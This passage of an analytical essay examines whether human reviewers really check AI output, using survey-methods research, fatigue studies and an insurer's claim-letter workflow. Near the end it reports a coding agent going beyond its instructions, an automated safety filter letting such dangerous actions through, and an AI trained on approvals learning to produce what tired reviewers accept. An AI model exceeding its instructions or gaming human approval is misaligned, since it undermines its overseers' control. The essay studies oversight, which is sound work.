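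In the interleaved format (survey researchers write "interleafed"), these follow-up questions come immediately after each yes, so a person who is then asked "Have you ever held a part-time job?" can guess that another yes will bring more questions. In the grouped format, the interviewer first asks about full-time work, part-time work and self-employment, then returns to each yes for the details. By the time people discover that a yes leads to more questions, they have answered all the filters.

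Bach and colleagues used four sets of data in which researchers had assigned people to one format or the other at random:

| Survey | Filter questions | Said yes, interleaved | Said yes, grouped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch online panel, April 2012 | 13 | 36.6% | 42.9% |
| Dutch online panel, May 2012 | 13 | 35.6% | 43.3% |
| German telephone survey, 2011 | 18 | 37.9% | 42.4% |
| American face-to-face survey, 2013 | 16 | 46.2% | 49.5% |

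The paper's table swaps the two format labels, as its text and later analysis show. The American difference could be due to chance. In the other three surveys, people in the interleaved format said yes to about one fewer question. This change is small per person, but it always shortens the interview.

Bach and colleagues found little sign that the effect was strongest among people who had been hard to recruit. They had expected it to be, since these people presumably wanted to finish soonest. An insurer therefore can't count on avoiding the problem by choosing keen reviewers.

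### Whether the extra yeses are true

People might say yes more often in the grouped format because they are being honest, or because nothing stops them from agreeing with everything. Researchers need outside records to tell which, and the two best-known studies with such records reached different conclusions.

Kreuter, McCulloch and colleagues (2011), in *The Effects of Asking Filter Questions in Interleafed Versus Grouped Format*, asked mostly about topics that aren't embarrassing to discuss, and could check some of the answers. The gap between the formats grew as people answered more filter questions, and it was larger when the follow-up questions were harder. Both results suggest that people learn that a yes leads to more questions, and avoid saying yes more when those questions take more effort. But in the grouped format, the filter answers were no more accurate, and people left more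 of the follow-up questions unanswered.

Eckman, Kreuter and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the mechanisms of misreporting to filter questions in surveys*, linked the German telephone survey to administrative records and found that the grouped format produced more accurate answers. The records supported motivated misreporting strongly and the rival explanation, acquiescence, less so. Eckman and colleagues also report that the misreporting does not always occur.

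The 2014 study deserves more weight on accuracy because it was designed to decide between the two explanations. A later experiment is consistent with it. In *Misreporting to Looping Questions in Surveys*, Eckman and Kreuter (2018) asked 1,102 people in Germany about every employer they had worked for and every place they had lived. Half first gave the total number and then answered four questions about each. The others described one employer or place and were then asked whether there was another. This second group could anticipate the next round of questions, and they reported about one fewer job or home on average. Twenty-nine of them said they had never been employed, compared with two in the other group, although the researchers had selected only people who had worked. Among the 679 who let the researchers consult their social security records, those who gave the total first were more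 often right about their number of employers.

However, people who had committed to a number gave worse details. By the fifth job or home, they left an average of 1.9 of the four follow-up questions unanswered, compared with less than 0.3 in the other group. Some of that difference may arise because people in the other group could stop at any time and left out the jobs they remembered poorly.

Not everyone was trying to finish early. Of the people who had given a total, 22% added at least one more job or home when asked at the end whether they had forgotten anything, even though they knew this would bring more questions.

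An insurer that hides the work involved in flagging an output can therefore expect reviewers to report more suspected faults but describe them less well.

### Checking an AI's emissions figures

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports a large experiment on how extra work affects people who review AI suggestions. In it, 2,784 people in the United States checked greenhouse-gas figures from company reports. Each screen showed a table from a report and a sentence such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI." (Scope 3 covers indirect emissions, such as those from business travel.) Participants chose "correct" or "incorrect". The researchers had written the suggestions themselves, without using an AI, so they knew which were wrong.

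Everyone saw the same ten tables. The researchers varied three things at random:

- Half the participants had to type in the right value whenever they chose "incorrect". The others only had to choose.
- For half the participants, the AI was right on all of the first three tables. For the others, it was wrong on all three.
- Half were told that the most accurate 10% would earn a bonus of £0.75, on top of £1.95 for the task.

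Beck and colleagues measured performance on the remaining seven tables, where four suggestions were wrong and three were right. They expected the typing requirement to discourage people from flagging errors. People who had to supply a value did make significantly fewer corrections. They missed more of the AI's errors but also raised fewer false alarms.

The abstract warns that requiring corrections "reduced human engagement" and made people more inclined to accept wrong suggestions. But in the results section, people who had to supply corrections were right on 68% of the tables, against 66% for the others, a small but statistically significant advantage (p = 0.028). Accuracy did not differ between the groups in models that adjusted for people's age, sex, ethnicity, attitudes to AI and time on the task.

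These findings are compatible because accuracy combines two kinds of mistake. The requirement led people to miss more errors but wrongly reject fewer sound suggestions, and the second effect offset the first. The experiment does not support the abstract's phrase about engagement, because Beck and colleagues counted corrections, and someone can make fewer corrections either because they have stopped looking or because they have looked again and found that the AI was right.

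With four faulty tables and three sound ones, if the catch rate falls, accuracy can hold steady only if the false-alarm rate falls by more. For example, if the catch rate fell by 3 percentage points, the false-alarm rate would have to fall by 4. The gap between the two rates, which is a better sign of evaluation than accuracy, would then widen by 1 point. Requiring reviewers to type the right figure may have helped reduce false alarms, because a reviewer who suspects an error must first find the right figure, and will drop the suspicion if the only one that fits is the AI's.

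Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how often the AI is wrong and how much harm each mistake does. The insurer has 6 faulty letters a day and 114 sound ones. With the same changes of 3 and 4 points, a reviewer would miss one more faulty letter about every five or six days and return four or five fewer sound letters each day. That is one extra missed error for every 25 needless returns avoided. An insurer whose typical error is a €300 overpayment might accept this, but a hospital checking drug doses should not.

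The typing was also little work, since the table was on the same screen and the task had only ten tables. Beck and colleagues warn that corrections might feel more demanding later in a longer task. A reviewer who has to write up a fault from a 60-page claim file has much more work to avoid, and Kreuter and colleagues' survey suggests that harder follow-ups put more people off.

### Bonuses, attitudes and kinds of error

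The bonus had no meaningful effect on any measure. Beck and colleagues suggest that participants were already doing their best, or that the bonus was too small or seemed unattainable. Participants had a one-in-ten chance of winning £0.75, so the bonus was worth 7.5 pence on average. We can therefore infer little from this result about the effect of a substantial reward.

Seeing the AI fail or succeed three times in a row did not affect how people handled the other seven tables either. This casts some doubt on the common assumption that a reviewer's first encounters with a system determine how much they trust it.

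People's general attitudes to AI mattered more. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had answered six questions about AI and automation. Those with less favourable views flagged more suggestions and raised more false alarms, but they missed fewer errors and were more accurate overall. The abstract describes attitudes as the strongest predictor of performance.

That doesn't mean the insurer should recruit sceptics. Four of the seven suggestions were wrong, so rejecting everything would have scored 57% and accepting everything 43%. Being ready to flag errors helped in that setting. At the insurer, accepting everything gives the right verdict on 95% of letters, so the same readiness would mostly produce false alarms. Beck and colleagues also measured attitudes rather than assigning them, so sceptical participants may have differed in other ways.

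The kind of error made a larger difference than anything the researchers varied:

| The AI's error | Share of participants who caught it |
|---|---|
| A misspelt figure, such as two confused digits | 82% |
| A real figure from the wrong year or category | about 77% |
| A figure that the task's rules excluded | 31% |

The rules were at the bottom of every screen, but participants had to understand them to see the problem. One sound suggestion, from a table in a BlackBerry report, depended on a technical distinction between two ways of counting emissions from electricity, and only 21% of participants accepted it.

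A letter that ignores the excess contains the hard kind of error, because its figure is real but a rule makes it wrong. If reviewers catch few of these errors, making letters easier to flag won't help much, because reviewers can't flag an error they haven't noticed.

### When a suspicion is worth reporting

For a fault that the reviewer does half notice, simple arithmetic shows how much the form matters. Flagging a letter takes extra effort whether or not the letter is wrong, but it achieves something only if the letter is wrong. A reviewer who weighs one against the other will flag when

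suspicion > extra effort ÷ perceived value of a catch

Suspicion is the probability the reviewer assigns to the letter being faulty. Extra effort is how much longer it takes to flag a letter than to approve it. The perceived value of a catch is how much effort the reviewer thinks stopping one faulty letter is worth.

Suppose that value is 10 minutes. If a report takes one minute, the reviewer flags any letter that seems more than 10% likely to be wrong. If it takes five minutes, the threshold is 50%, so the reviewer signs a letter they think has a 40% chance of being wrong. If the reviewer judges the odds well, four in ten such letters will be faulty, and their signed forms will look like all the others.

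A backlog raises the threshold further. *Queue & AI* (2026), a mathematical model of people who check AI drafts, includes the delay that each minute of review imposes on the tasks waiting behind it. In the model, the level of risk at which review becomes worthwhile rises with the cost of that delay and falls with the cost of an escaped error. For the insurer's reviewer, a queue that makes every minute feel twice as expensive has the same effect as halving the value of a catch:

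| Extra effort to flag | Threshold if a catch is worth 10 minutes | Threshold if a catch is worth 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 5% | 10% |
| 1 minute | 10% | 20% |
| 5 minutes | 50% | 100% |

In the bottom right-hand corner, the reviewer does not report even a letter that is almost certainly wrong.

The insurer that employs the reviewer would want a much lower threshold for filing a report. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a study of the time that AI saves, includes an experiment in which an escaped error takes up 10 hours and a full check of a draft takes 27 minutes. With those figures, a full check saves time on average once more than 4.5% of drafts are wrong (27 ÷ 600). If an escaped error takes up 10 hours of the insurer's time too, a five-minute report is worth filing whenever the chance of an error exceeds 0.8% (5 ÷ 600). The reviewer's threshold for the same report is 50%,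 because catching an error is worth 10 minutes to the reviewer and 600 to the insurer.

The rule has an obvious flaw. If flagging took no extra effort, the threshold would be zero and the reviewer would return every letter that was not certainly right. Real reviewers hold back because needless returns annoy colleagues and delay customers. Adding that cost to both parts of the fraction repairs the rule:

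threshold = (extra effort + cost of a false alarm) ÷ (value of a catch + cost of a false alarm)

If a false alarm is as bad for the reviewer as losing one minute, the threshold is 9% when reporting takes no extra effort, 18% when the report takes one minute and 55% when it takes five minutes.

Nobody has measured these quantities in reviewers, who surely don't calculate fractions, but the rule fits what Beck and colleagues observed. When flagging takes more work, people drop the flags they are least sure of. Those flags are more often mistaken, so people raise fewer false alarms but also catch fewer errors.

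### Making the two answers cost the same

An organisation can make rejecting and approving equally laborious by making rejection easier or approval harder. The reviewer in the first example, who catches half the faulty letters, flags 9 letters a day and signs 111. Cutting the report on each flagged letter from five minutes to one would save 36 minutes a day. Adding four minutes of work to each approval would take 444 minutes, nearly the whole of an eight-hour day. The insurer should therefore try shortening the report before adding work to approvals.

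Where approval needs more work, that work should be part of the check. The insurer's rewritten form does this for the amount by having reviewers enter the same three figures for every letter. If the figures don't match the letter, reviewers are asked to reread the document. People avoid follow-up questions like this, but these reviewers enter their figures before they see the letter, so they don't know which figures would avoid the request.

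In other parts of that form, reporting a fault still takes more effort than staying silent. For example, the reviewer has to type to use the optional field for other faults. A button marked "something else is wrong here", which the reviewer can place beside a line of the letter, would reduce that effort.

Making rejection too easy creates the opposite problem. If returning a letter takes less time than checking it, a reviewer can clear a queue by returning everything. Requiring the reviewer to point to a line and choose the kind of fault adds a few seconds, but it means they must have a fault in mind.

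**Postponing the follow-ups.** The insurer could let reviewers flag letters during the day and write the reports at four o'clock. Like the grouped format, this gives people time to forget what they were answering about. *A Qualitative Study on the Effects of Grouped versus Interleafed Filter Questions* (Clark-Fobia, Kephart and Nelson, 2018) describes 59 US Census Bureau test interviews about household spending. When the follow-up questions came later, some people could not remember having said yes, and some gave details of the wrong purchase. Of the 15 people who tried both formats, 10 strongly preferred to give the details right after each yes. A reviewer who returns to a flagged letter hours later would have to reopen the file and find the fault again.

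Postponement also works in surveys partly because people don't know what is coming, but reviewers would know by their second day. Repetition does not always make people evasive. Eckman's overview reports no decline in quality among more than 10,000 people who took part in four rounds of a US spending survey. But four interviews give someone much less practice at avoiding questions than reviewing 120 letters a day.

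**Passing the follow-ups to someone else.** Beck and colleagues recommend that one group judge whether the AI is right and another correct the cases it flags. Flagging a case then takes the first reviewer almost no effort. Their experiment tested only the first half of this arrangement. The people who only had to choose "incorrect" caught more errors but also raised more false alarms. At the insurer, the reviewer in the example would pass on nine letters a day to a second person, three of them faulty. With one letter in three wrong instead of one in twenty, the second person has good reason to look carefully. This seems the best remedy for a large department, provided the first reviewer marks the suspect line so that the second doesn't have to start from scratch. A small team may have nobody to pass the letters to.

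Kreuter, Eckman and Tourangeau (2020), in *The Salience of Survey Burden and Its Effect on Response Behavior*, found that people said yes more often when the follow-up questions varied slightly and the task felt less repetitive. They said yes less often when the screen greyed out the questions they no longer had to answer. A form that shows an empty fault report, and greys it out as soon as the reviewer clicks "correct", would make it obvious that approving means less work.

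### Requiring written reasons

Many organisations ask for a written justification only when a person overrides the AI, which makes disagreeing more work than agreeing. Beck and colleagues ask whether loan officers who have to document why they rejected an AI's recommendation behave like the participants in their experiment. It is impossible to tell from that experiment, but writing a paragraph of justification is more work than typing one number.

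Requiring reasons for both answers, as Huang and colleagues' protocol for accountants does, removes the imbalance. But at 30 seconds each, writing 120 reasons would take an hour a day, and reviewers would soon have a stock sentence to paste, such as "Checked against the claim file and found correct."

Such boilerplate fails the test for evaluation, because the reviewer would have pasted the same sentence under a faulty letter. The insurer could forbid it and demand specifics, such as "Invoice €2,400, less excess €300, gives €2,100." But the rewritten form already collects those figures in fields, which are quicker to fill in and which software can check. Free text is more useful where no field can hold the answer, such as when an experienced handler judges whether damage was gradual and the claim should therefore fail. The insurer could require a written reason only for that decision, whichever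 way it goes.

Reviewers can now also have a chatbot write the reason, as a survey respondent can have one answer an open question. The result will be fluent and specific to the letter, so a search for repeated sentences won't find it. If the chatbot is given only the letter, it can't take the excess into account and may well explain why €2,400 is right. A reviewer who did check the file might also use a chatbot to tidy a hasty note, and the two texts could look much the same.

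But a chatbot that can open the claim file may find the error. *Counting the Bandages* describes an experiment in which an AI model reviewed another model's drafts, and the researchers controlled how many source lines it could look up. It caught none of the faulty drafts with no look-ups, 32% with one, 48% with three and all of them with nine. In a related test, it fixed the wrong figure in all 20 reviews where it had looked up a line that exposed the error. The model caught errors by consulting the source, as people do. An insurer with a tool like this should run it on every letter before the reviewer sees it. If reviewers use it privately to fill in the reason box, the insurer will mistake a software check for a second check by a person.

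Using AI to grade the reasons would create another problem. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), an AI judged comments that human and AI reviewers had made on scientific papers. Of the 41 comments it wrongly marked as incorrect, 29 came from humans, and of the 13 it wrongly accepted, 10 came from AI reviewers. These counts don't show how much more likely each mistake was for one group than the other, because they aren't rates. The examples are more informative. The AI treated one human reviewer's informal wording as a factual error, and it accepted a weak objection from an AI reviewer that invoked "the identifiability problem inherent in compositional data".

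A similar grader at the insurer might mark down a handler who writes "excess missing, see p. 4" and pass a polished paragraph that never mentions the excess. Handlers who noticed this would let a chatbot write their reasons. They couldn't do that when a supervisor asked them in person about a signed letter.

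## How many reviews one person can do with care

Each of the insurer's reviewers has eight hours for 120 letters, or four minutes a letter without a break. If the form has five questions and each answer takes 20 seconds to enter once the reviewer knows it, filling in the forms takes 200 minutes a day. If finding the answers in the claim file takes three minutes a letter, that adds six hours, for a total of 9 hours and 20 minutes.

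Reviewers can save this time only on the file, because the software holds each letter back until the form is complete. The forms leave 280 minutes a day for checking, or 140 seconds a letter. If breaks, returned letters and colleagues' questions take up two hours, that falls to 80 seconds, less than half of what the check needs. Each question added to the form takes another 40 minutes a day, so a manager who adds one in response to a missed error may get less checking than before.

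The calculation also assumes that people check the hundredth letter as well as the first.

### Tiredness within a session

Respondent fatigue is the decline in care as a person answers more questions. Researchers measure it by varying the length of a questionnaire or shuffling its parts. If the order were fixed, late answers might differ from early ones only because the questions were different.

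In *Effects of Questionnaire Length on Response Quality*, Herzog and Bachman (1981) compared 1,050 American high-school seniors who filled in a long questionnaire with national samples who filled in shorter ones. When a large set of items came late in the long questionnaire, students were more likely to give most or all of them the same answer. The students came from only nine schools, so they may have differed from the national samples in other ways.

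Galesic and Bosnjak (2009), in *Effects of Questionnaire Length on Participation and Indicators of Response Quality*, avoided this problem by putting the blocks of a web survey in random order. When a block came later, people answered it faster, wrote less in reply to open questions and varied their ratings less. The researchers also told people, at random, that the survey would take 10, 20 or 30 minutes. 75% of those told 10 minutes started it, compared with 62% of those told 30. The insurer's reviewers can't decline, so those who would have refused a long survey still fill in the forms.

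The largest effects come from long interviews. *Exhaustive or Exhausting?* (Jeong, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2022) shuffled three parts of a household survey of about 2.5 hours in Liberia and Malawi. When people had to list things themselves, such as gifts of money they had sent, an extra hour of interview cut the number they listed by 26% to 64% on the four topics with a clear effect. When the interviewer read out a fixed list, an extra hour made people 10% to 19% less likely to report an item, again on four topics. Total reported spending on food fell by 25%. The shuffling moved questions by half an hour at most, so the hourly figures are extrapolations. The interviewers were also getting tired. A similar experiment in Ghana, *Are we done yet?* (Ambler, Herskowitz and Maredia, 2021), asked about the work of each household member in random order. Each place further down the list reduced the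 number of activities reported for that person by 2.2%.

Longer questionnaires don't always produce worse answers. Hanson, Aizpurua and colleagues (*Surely Shorter is Better?*, 2025) sent Austrian households a questionnaire estimated to take either 35 or 50 minutes. Of the 121 questions in both versions, people skipped an average of 3.2 in the short one and 3.4 in the long one, and they varied their ratings as much in one as in the other. But both versions were long, people could pause at any time, and slightly fewer people answered the long version (34% against 38%), so the comparison may have missed some of the least patient people.

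These surveys are short compared with a claims department's work. Members of two German online panels told Revilla and Hoehne (2020) that a web survey should ideally take 10 to 15 minutes and at most 20 to 28. The insurer's reviewer has spent 28 minutes on forms alone by the seventeenth letter. If reviewers tire as interviewees do, their answers in the optional field for "anything else that is wrong" will probably get worse before their answers to the fixed questions, because they have to think of something to write there.

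Experts may keep performing well for longer. Psychologists have studied declining attention since the Second World War, when radar operators began to miss aircraft and submarines after 30 to 45 minutes. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, looked for the same decline among 360 specialists who read the mammograms (breast X-rays) of more than a million women in England. The specialists found cancer at the same rate throughout sessions of up to 200 cases without a 20-minute break. Their average time per woman fell from 74 seconds to 55, and the share of women they wanted to recall for more tests fell from 4.7% to 3.2%. Easier cases late in the session can't explain this, because in part of the data two specialists read the same cases in opposite orders and both showed the pattern.

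This is strong evidence that long sessions of real work don't necessarily make people miss more. But the specialists chose when to take breaks, and trained readers can learn a lot from a first glance at a mammogram. Claims reviewers may also speed up by not opening the file at all, while a specialist who speeds up still looks at the mammogram.

### Habits learned over weeks

A night's sleep should cure tiredness, but not the habits people have learned. Schonlau and Toepoel (2015), in *Straightlining in Web survey panels over time*, studied a Dutch online panel whose members answered some of the same questions every year. One block asked how much confidence they had in each of 16 institutions, on an 11-point scale. The share who gave all 16 the same score rose from 1.0% in the first year to 3.1% in the seventh. Other blocks where identical answers made little sense showed similar increases.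 Tiredness within a session can't easily explain a change from one year to the next.

A block of health questions was the exception, with hardly any increase, perhaps because its questions were more concrete. This mildly supports asking reviewers about invoices and dates instead of general correctness.

Panel members also rated most of the surveys they completed, using the same few questions each time. The share who gave identical ratings rose for about four years, to around 8%, and then dipped. A reviewer completes 120 forms in a day, which would take a panel member ten years at one a month. The percentages are small, but a reviewer has far more opportunity to form habits.

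Jeong and colleagues tried to separate tiredness from learned shortcuts. In a series of phone interviews, they shuffled the questions only after people had been through at least seven rounds. If people had simply learned to say no to avoid follow-ups, they should have done so from the start of each call, and the position of a question should not have mattered. Position did matter, which points to tiredness. However, in the long interviews people left out memorable items, such as livestock, as well as forgettable ones, which looks more like avoidance. Jeong and colleagues conclude that both tiredness and avoidance may have contributed.

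The insurer could tell fatigue from habit by looking at when reviewers miss faults. If they catch fewer each afternoon but recover by the next morning, they are tired, and shorter sessions should help. If their morning results also get worse from month to month, they have learned to fill in the form without checking, which rest breaks won't fix.

### Approving an AI agent's commands

Anthropic's August 2026 announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, gives the most direct measurement of people approving AI actions one after another. Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, which writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. In manual mode, it asks the user for permission before running many commands.

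Users approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for a piece of work. The contrast suggests that the same people can be critical when they have something substantial to read, which fits Ghosh and colleagues' finding that questions about an AI's plan can send people back to the source. But people may reject a plan because they have changed their minds about what they want, and most single commands are harmless, so 97% may be close to the right approval rate. The approval rate therefore can't show whether users read the requests.

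Anthropic therefore ran an experiment in which 1,053 professional testers, paid through a research company, worked on code in a test environment. Once in each session, Anthropic replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% of those who saw it early in the session refused, compared with about 5% of those who had already answered 50 or more requests.

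Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the 17% and 5% figures describe different people, and fatigue may not explain the fall. Testers who got through 50 requests may have been quicker to click from the beginning. The initial 17% is at least as troubling as the fall, because five out of six testers approved the command before they had much reason to be tired.

Nothing the testers approved could harm them. They were not working on their own code, and they knew that someone was evaluating them but not what for. Developers may be more careful with a system they will have to repair. Anthropic also had a reason to publish an unflattering result about human review, since it was explaining why it would replace most of the requests with an automated check. That check blocked 89% of the same commands, but the experiment counted only dangerous commands, so a check that blocked everything would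 have scored 100%.

The study is a baseline for structured attestations. The testers had a plain approval request with no questions, no signature and no source document to consult, so we can't tell from the result how much a form would have helped. It does show that an organisation can assume little about a reviewer who only has to click "approve".

Many users avoid even that click. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have at some point turned off permission requests, either entirely or for a kind of command, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the requests off.

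### Why rare faults are easy to miss

The session also contained only one dangerous command. People who seldom find what they are looking for tend to search less and to demand stronger evidence before they report it. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues describe a model in which experts can tell sick from healthy just as well when disease is rare, but spend less time on each image and become more willing to call it clear, so they miss a larger share of cases.

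A calculation shows how much the second change can matter. The insurer's imperfect reviewer catches 50% of faulty letters and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones. Suppose that each letter gives this reviewer an impression of how wrong it looks, that the impressions of faulty and sound letters follow two overlapping bell curves of equal width, and that the reviewer flags a letter when the impression passes some threshold. Moving only the threshold gives these results:

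| The reviewer flags a letter when it looks | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Faulty letters caught, of 6 | Sound letters returned, of 114 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly wrong | 73% | 15% | 4.4 | 17 |
| Fairly wrong | 50% | 5% | 3 | 6 |
| Very wrong | 25% | 1% | 1.5 | 1 |

The bottom reviewer tells letters apart as well as the top one but lets through 4.5 faults a day instead of 1.6. The gap between the two rates is also smaller, 24 points instead of 58. If a manager sees the gap narrow, that is therefore not enough to show that the reviewer has lost the ability to judge letters.

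Baggage screening is the standard example of a search for something rare. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues mention an undercover operation at an airport in which screeners missed more than 70% of mock knives, guns and explosives. We can't tell how much of that was due to rarity, because nobody ran the same test with weapons in half the bags. Anthropic's experiment has the same limitation.

Reviewers who become stricter about what they flag do not always miss more. In the English mammogram data, the specialists recalled fewer women as a session went on without finding fewer cancers, perhaps because at the start they recalled women with only the faintest signs. In a Norwegian programme, however, radiologists found about 5% fewer cancers over the first 100 cases while false alarms fell by 19%. Becoming stricter is less risky for a reviewer who starts out flagging anything slightly odd than for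 one who flags only obvious errors.

At the insurer, one letter in 20 is faulty, so a reviewer who works steadily meets a fault about every 80 minutes, or six a day. If a better AI system cut that to one letter in 100, each reviewer would meet about 1.2 faults a day and might get worse at noticing them. Customers would still be better off overall, because even if the catch rate fell from 50% to 25%, each reviewer would let through 0.9 faulty letters a day instead of three. But the improvement would come from the software, and each paid reviewer would stop about one faulty letter every three days.

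### The argument that oversight wears down the overseer

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) is more pessimistic, arguing that "oversight degrades the overseer". To oversee an AI agent, a person has to stay attentive, follow what the system is doing and know the underlying work well enough to judge it. People keep these abilities through practice, and they get less of it as the system does more. They are therefore least prepared when the system fails in an unusual way. Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation.

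They add that the AI itself could get worse. If a developer treats approvals as signs of good work and trains on them, the system may learn to produce whatever tired people approve, such as confident summaries that are easy to skim. The insurer would run this risk if it used signed letters to train the next version of its system, because the system would learn from every fault that a reviewer missed as if it were good work.

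The paper's evidence is weaker than its conclusion. As evidence of lost skill, it cites a study of doctors who performed colonoscopies with AI and an experiment that found reduced connectivity in the brains of people who wrote essays with a language model. Both studied people who used AI to do a task, not people who checked its finished work, and brain connectivity doesn't measure how many errors a reviewer catches. The paper also cites programmers who say they find it dull to supervise coding agents, and research showing that experienced developers assume code is correct if it passes its tests. Boredom and shortcuts are reasons to expect poor reviewing, but bored reviewers haven't necessarily lost any skill.

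None of this evidence measures whether the same reviewers catch fewer faults after months of overseeing AI than they did at the start, which is the evidence the argument most needs. Anthropic's experiment doesn't measure this, because a programmer who approves a destructive command after 50 requests hasn't forgotten in an afternoon what the command does. The mammogram study doesn't either, because it followed specialists within sessions and not over years of working with AI.

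Mitchell and colleagues reply to the objection that people will adapt to overseeing agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine user judges a document, whereas an overseer has to follow a many-step plan while the agent carries it out. The Dutch panel suggests another reply, which is that some people adapt to a repeated task by putting in less effort.

The argument is most convincing for people who never had the skill. A claims handler with ten years' experience knows what a letter should say about storm damage, but a recruit who joins after the AI arrives may only ever review letters. In ten years the department may have nobody who has written one. The insurer could test for this by having its reviewers assess some claims without AI when they start and again a year later. If it also had a random half of them handle a few claims a week without AI, it would learn whether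 practice protects their skill.

The remedies that Mitchell and colleagues propose include regular unaided work, enforced breaks, rotation between tasks, and letting an agent finish a unit of work so that a person can review all of it at once. The mammogram study is a reason to be cautious about enforced breaks, because specialists recalled more healthy women after a break but found no more cancers. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues recommend uninterrupted sessions whose length the expert chooses. The insurer could let reviewers decide when to stop, but it would have to lower the quota first, because 120 letters a day doesn't leave them time to do so.

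### Dividing the time among the letters

Suppose a reviewer can spend six hours a day reviewing. A full check, including the form, takes 4 minutes and 40 seconds, so the reviewer has time for 77 of the 120 letters, and the insurer has to decide what to leave out.

The comparison below rests on some invented assumptions. Of the six faulty letters, three have a wrong amount, one has a wrong fact and two apply the wrong policy clause. Reviewers catch 80% of the faults they check for. The short form takes 170 seconds and leaves out the policy clause check, which was the slowest when the insurer timed its questions.

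| Approach | Time | Faults caught, of 6 | What nobody checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full check of all 120 letters | 9 hours 20 minutes | 4.8 | Faults that no question covers |
| Short form on all 120 letters | 5 hours 40 minutes | 3.2 | The policy clause, on every letter |
| Full check of 77 letters chosen at random | 6 hours | 3.1 | 43 letters, with about 2 faults |
| Full check of the 57 riskiest letters and 20 others at random | 6 hours | 3.7 | 43 letters, with 1 or 2 faults |

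The short form and the random sample catch about the same number of faults. But under the short form, every letter that applies the wrong clause goes out until a customer complains, whereas a random sample can reveal any kind of fault. The insurer can also use the sample to estimate how many faults are in the letters that nobody read, which neither of the other approaches allows unless it includes some random selection.

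Concentrating on risky letters does best here because the 57 riskiest letters are assumed to contain four of the six faults. If the ranking were no better than chance, this approach would catch 3.1 faults, the same as the random sample. A ranking based on the AI's own confidence would be especially doubtful, because its confidence may be highest on letters where it has overlooked an excess. The 20 random letters each day test the ranking. Over a month of 20 working days, these 400 supposedly safe letters should reveal about ten faults, and many more than that would mean the ranking is wrong.

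Sorting the letters should also mean that the reviewer sees faults more often. If three of the 30 riskiest letters were faulty, a reviewer who worked through those 30 in one session would see a fault in one letter in ten, twice the usual share.

Anthropic's automated check concentrates review in practice, and an earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports its error rates. Commands that only read files skip the check, as do edits inside the user's project, which the user can inspect and undo later. A fast filter checks everything else, and a slower one re-examines only what the fast filter flags. The slower filter cut false alarms on ordinary traffic from 8.5% of actions to 0.4%. But on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions, it raised the share of dangerous actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%.

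In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the slower filter had detected the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. An experienced handler who gets only the letters a colleague has flagged could make a similar mistake by finding a plausible reason why a doubtful payment is fine. The handler also never sees the faults the colleague missed.

Some letters, such as refusals, should get a full check whatever their rank. A refusal that nobody looks at may count as an automated decision under the GDPR, and a wrongly refused claim may harm a customer far more than a €300 overpayment harms the company. Payments of a few hundred euros are better suited to sampling, because the insurer can usually correct them later.

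An insurer can still have every letter fully checked, but it will need 14 reviewers for every nine it has now.

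## Finding out whether reviewers evaluated

An insurer that hires five more reviewers for every nine it has will want to know whether reviewers use the extra time to check letters. It can't learn this from the completion rate, because the software makes that rate 100% whatever the reviewers do.

The approval rate is not much better. *Data Subject Rights*, a brochure from the Abu Dhabi Global Market (ADGM), a financial free zone, recommends monitoring how often reviewers accept or reject an AI's output. The rate is worth recording because a sudden change may point to a fault in the AI or a new shortcut among the reviewers. But the imperfect reviewer in the first example returns 9 of the 120 letters, including 3 faulty ones, and approves the other 92.5%. A colleague who returned 9 letters at random would have the same approval rate and on most days would catch no faulty letters.

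The insurer can't find out by asking reviewers, either. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,503 Americans, many of whom said they check AI output, but a survey can't measure how well they do it. A simulation with 20 primary care doctors suggests that reviewers' confidence is a poor guide to whether they catch errors. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that Biro and colleagues gave the doctors 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. According to Epocrates, 75% of the doctors found the drafts safe, yet they sent 35% to 45% of the erroneous ones unedited. Medical Economics reports that all but one doctor sent at least one erroneous reply.

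*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term *fictional human oversight* for arrangements that look like human control but are weak in practice. It recommends testing whether reviewers have the expertise, time, evidence and authority to judge independently, instead of counting their presence as control. Planting known faults directly tests whether reviewers would give different answers for a faulty letter. Time records and answer patterns provide only indirect evidence of this, and attention checks are slightly more direct.

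### Times and answer patterns

Paradata are records of how a person filled in a form, such as the time per question and any changed answers. The insurer's software could collect several kinds at almost no cost:

| Measure | How to calculate it | What it misses | How a reviewer could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Seconds between opening a letter and signing it | What the reviewer did in that time | Leave the letter open and do something else |
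| Documents opened | Share of signed letters for which the reviewer opened the invoice | Whether the reviewer read it | Open the invoice and close it |
| Identical answers | Share of blocks in which every item got the same answer | Whether the letter deserved those answers | Change an answer at random |
| Repeated text | Share of comments that match an earlier one once names and figures are removed | Whether the stock phrase was true | Have a chatbot reword it |

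These measures are better at showing that a reviewer didn't evaluate an output than at showing that they did. If the log shows that a reviewer never opened the invoice, and the amount appears only there and in the AI's letter, the reviewer can't have checked the amount. A record that the reviewer opened the invoice is much weaker evidence that they checked it.

Barge and Gehlbach (2012) give the fullest worked example in *Using the Theory of Satisficing to Evaluate the Quality of Survey Data*. They analysed two web surveys of students, one with 20,952 respondents at 15 institutions in Lithuania and a smaller one at a selective American university. For each student they calculated four scores between 0 and 1: the share of the survey left unfinished, the share of questions skipped, the share of blocks answered identically, and a score for rushing. They added these scores to get an index of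 satisficing.

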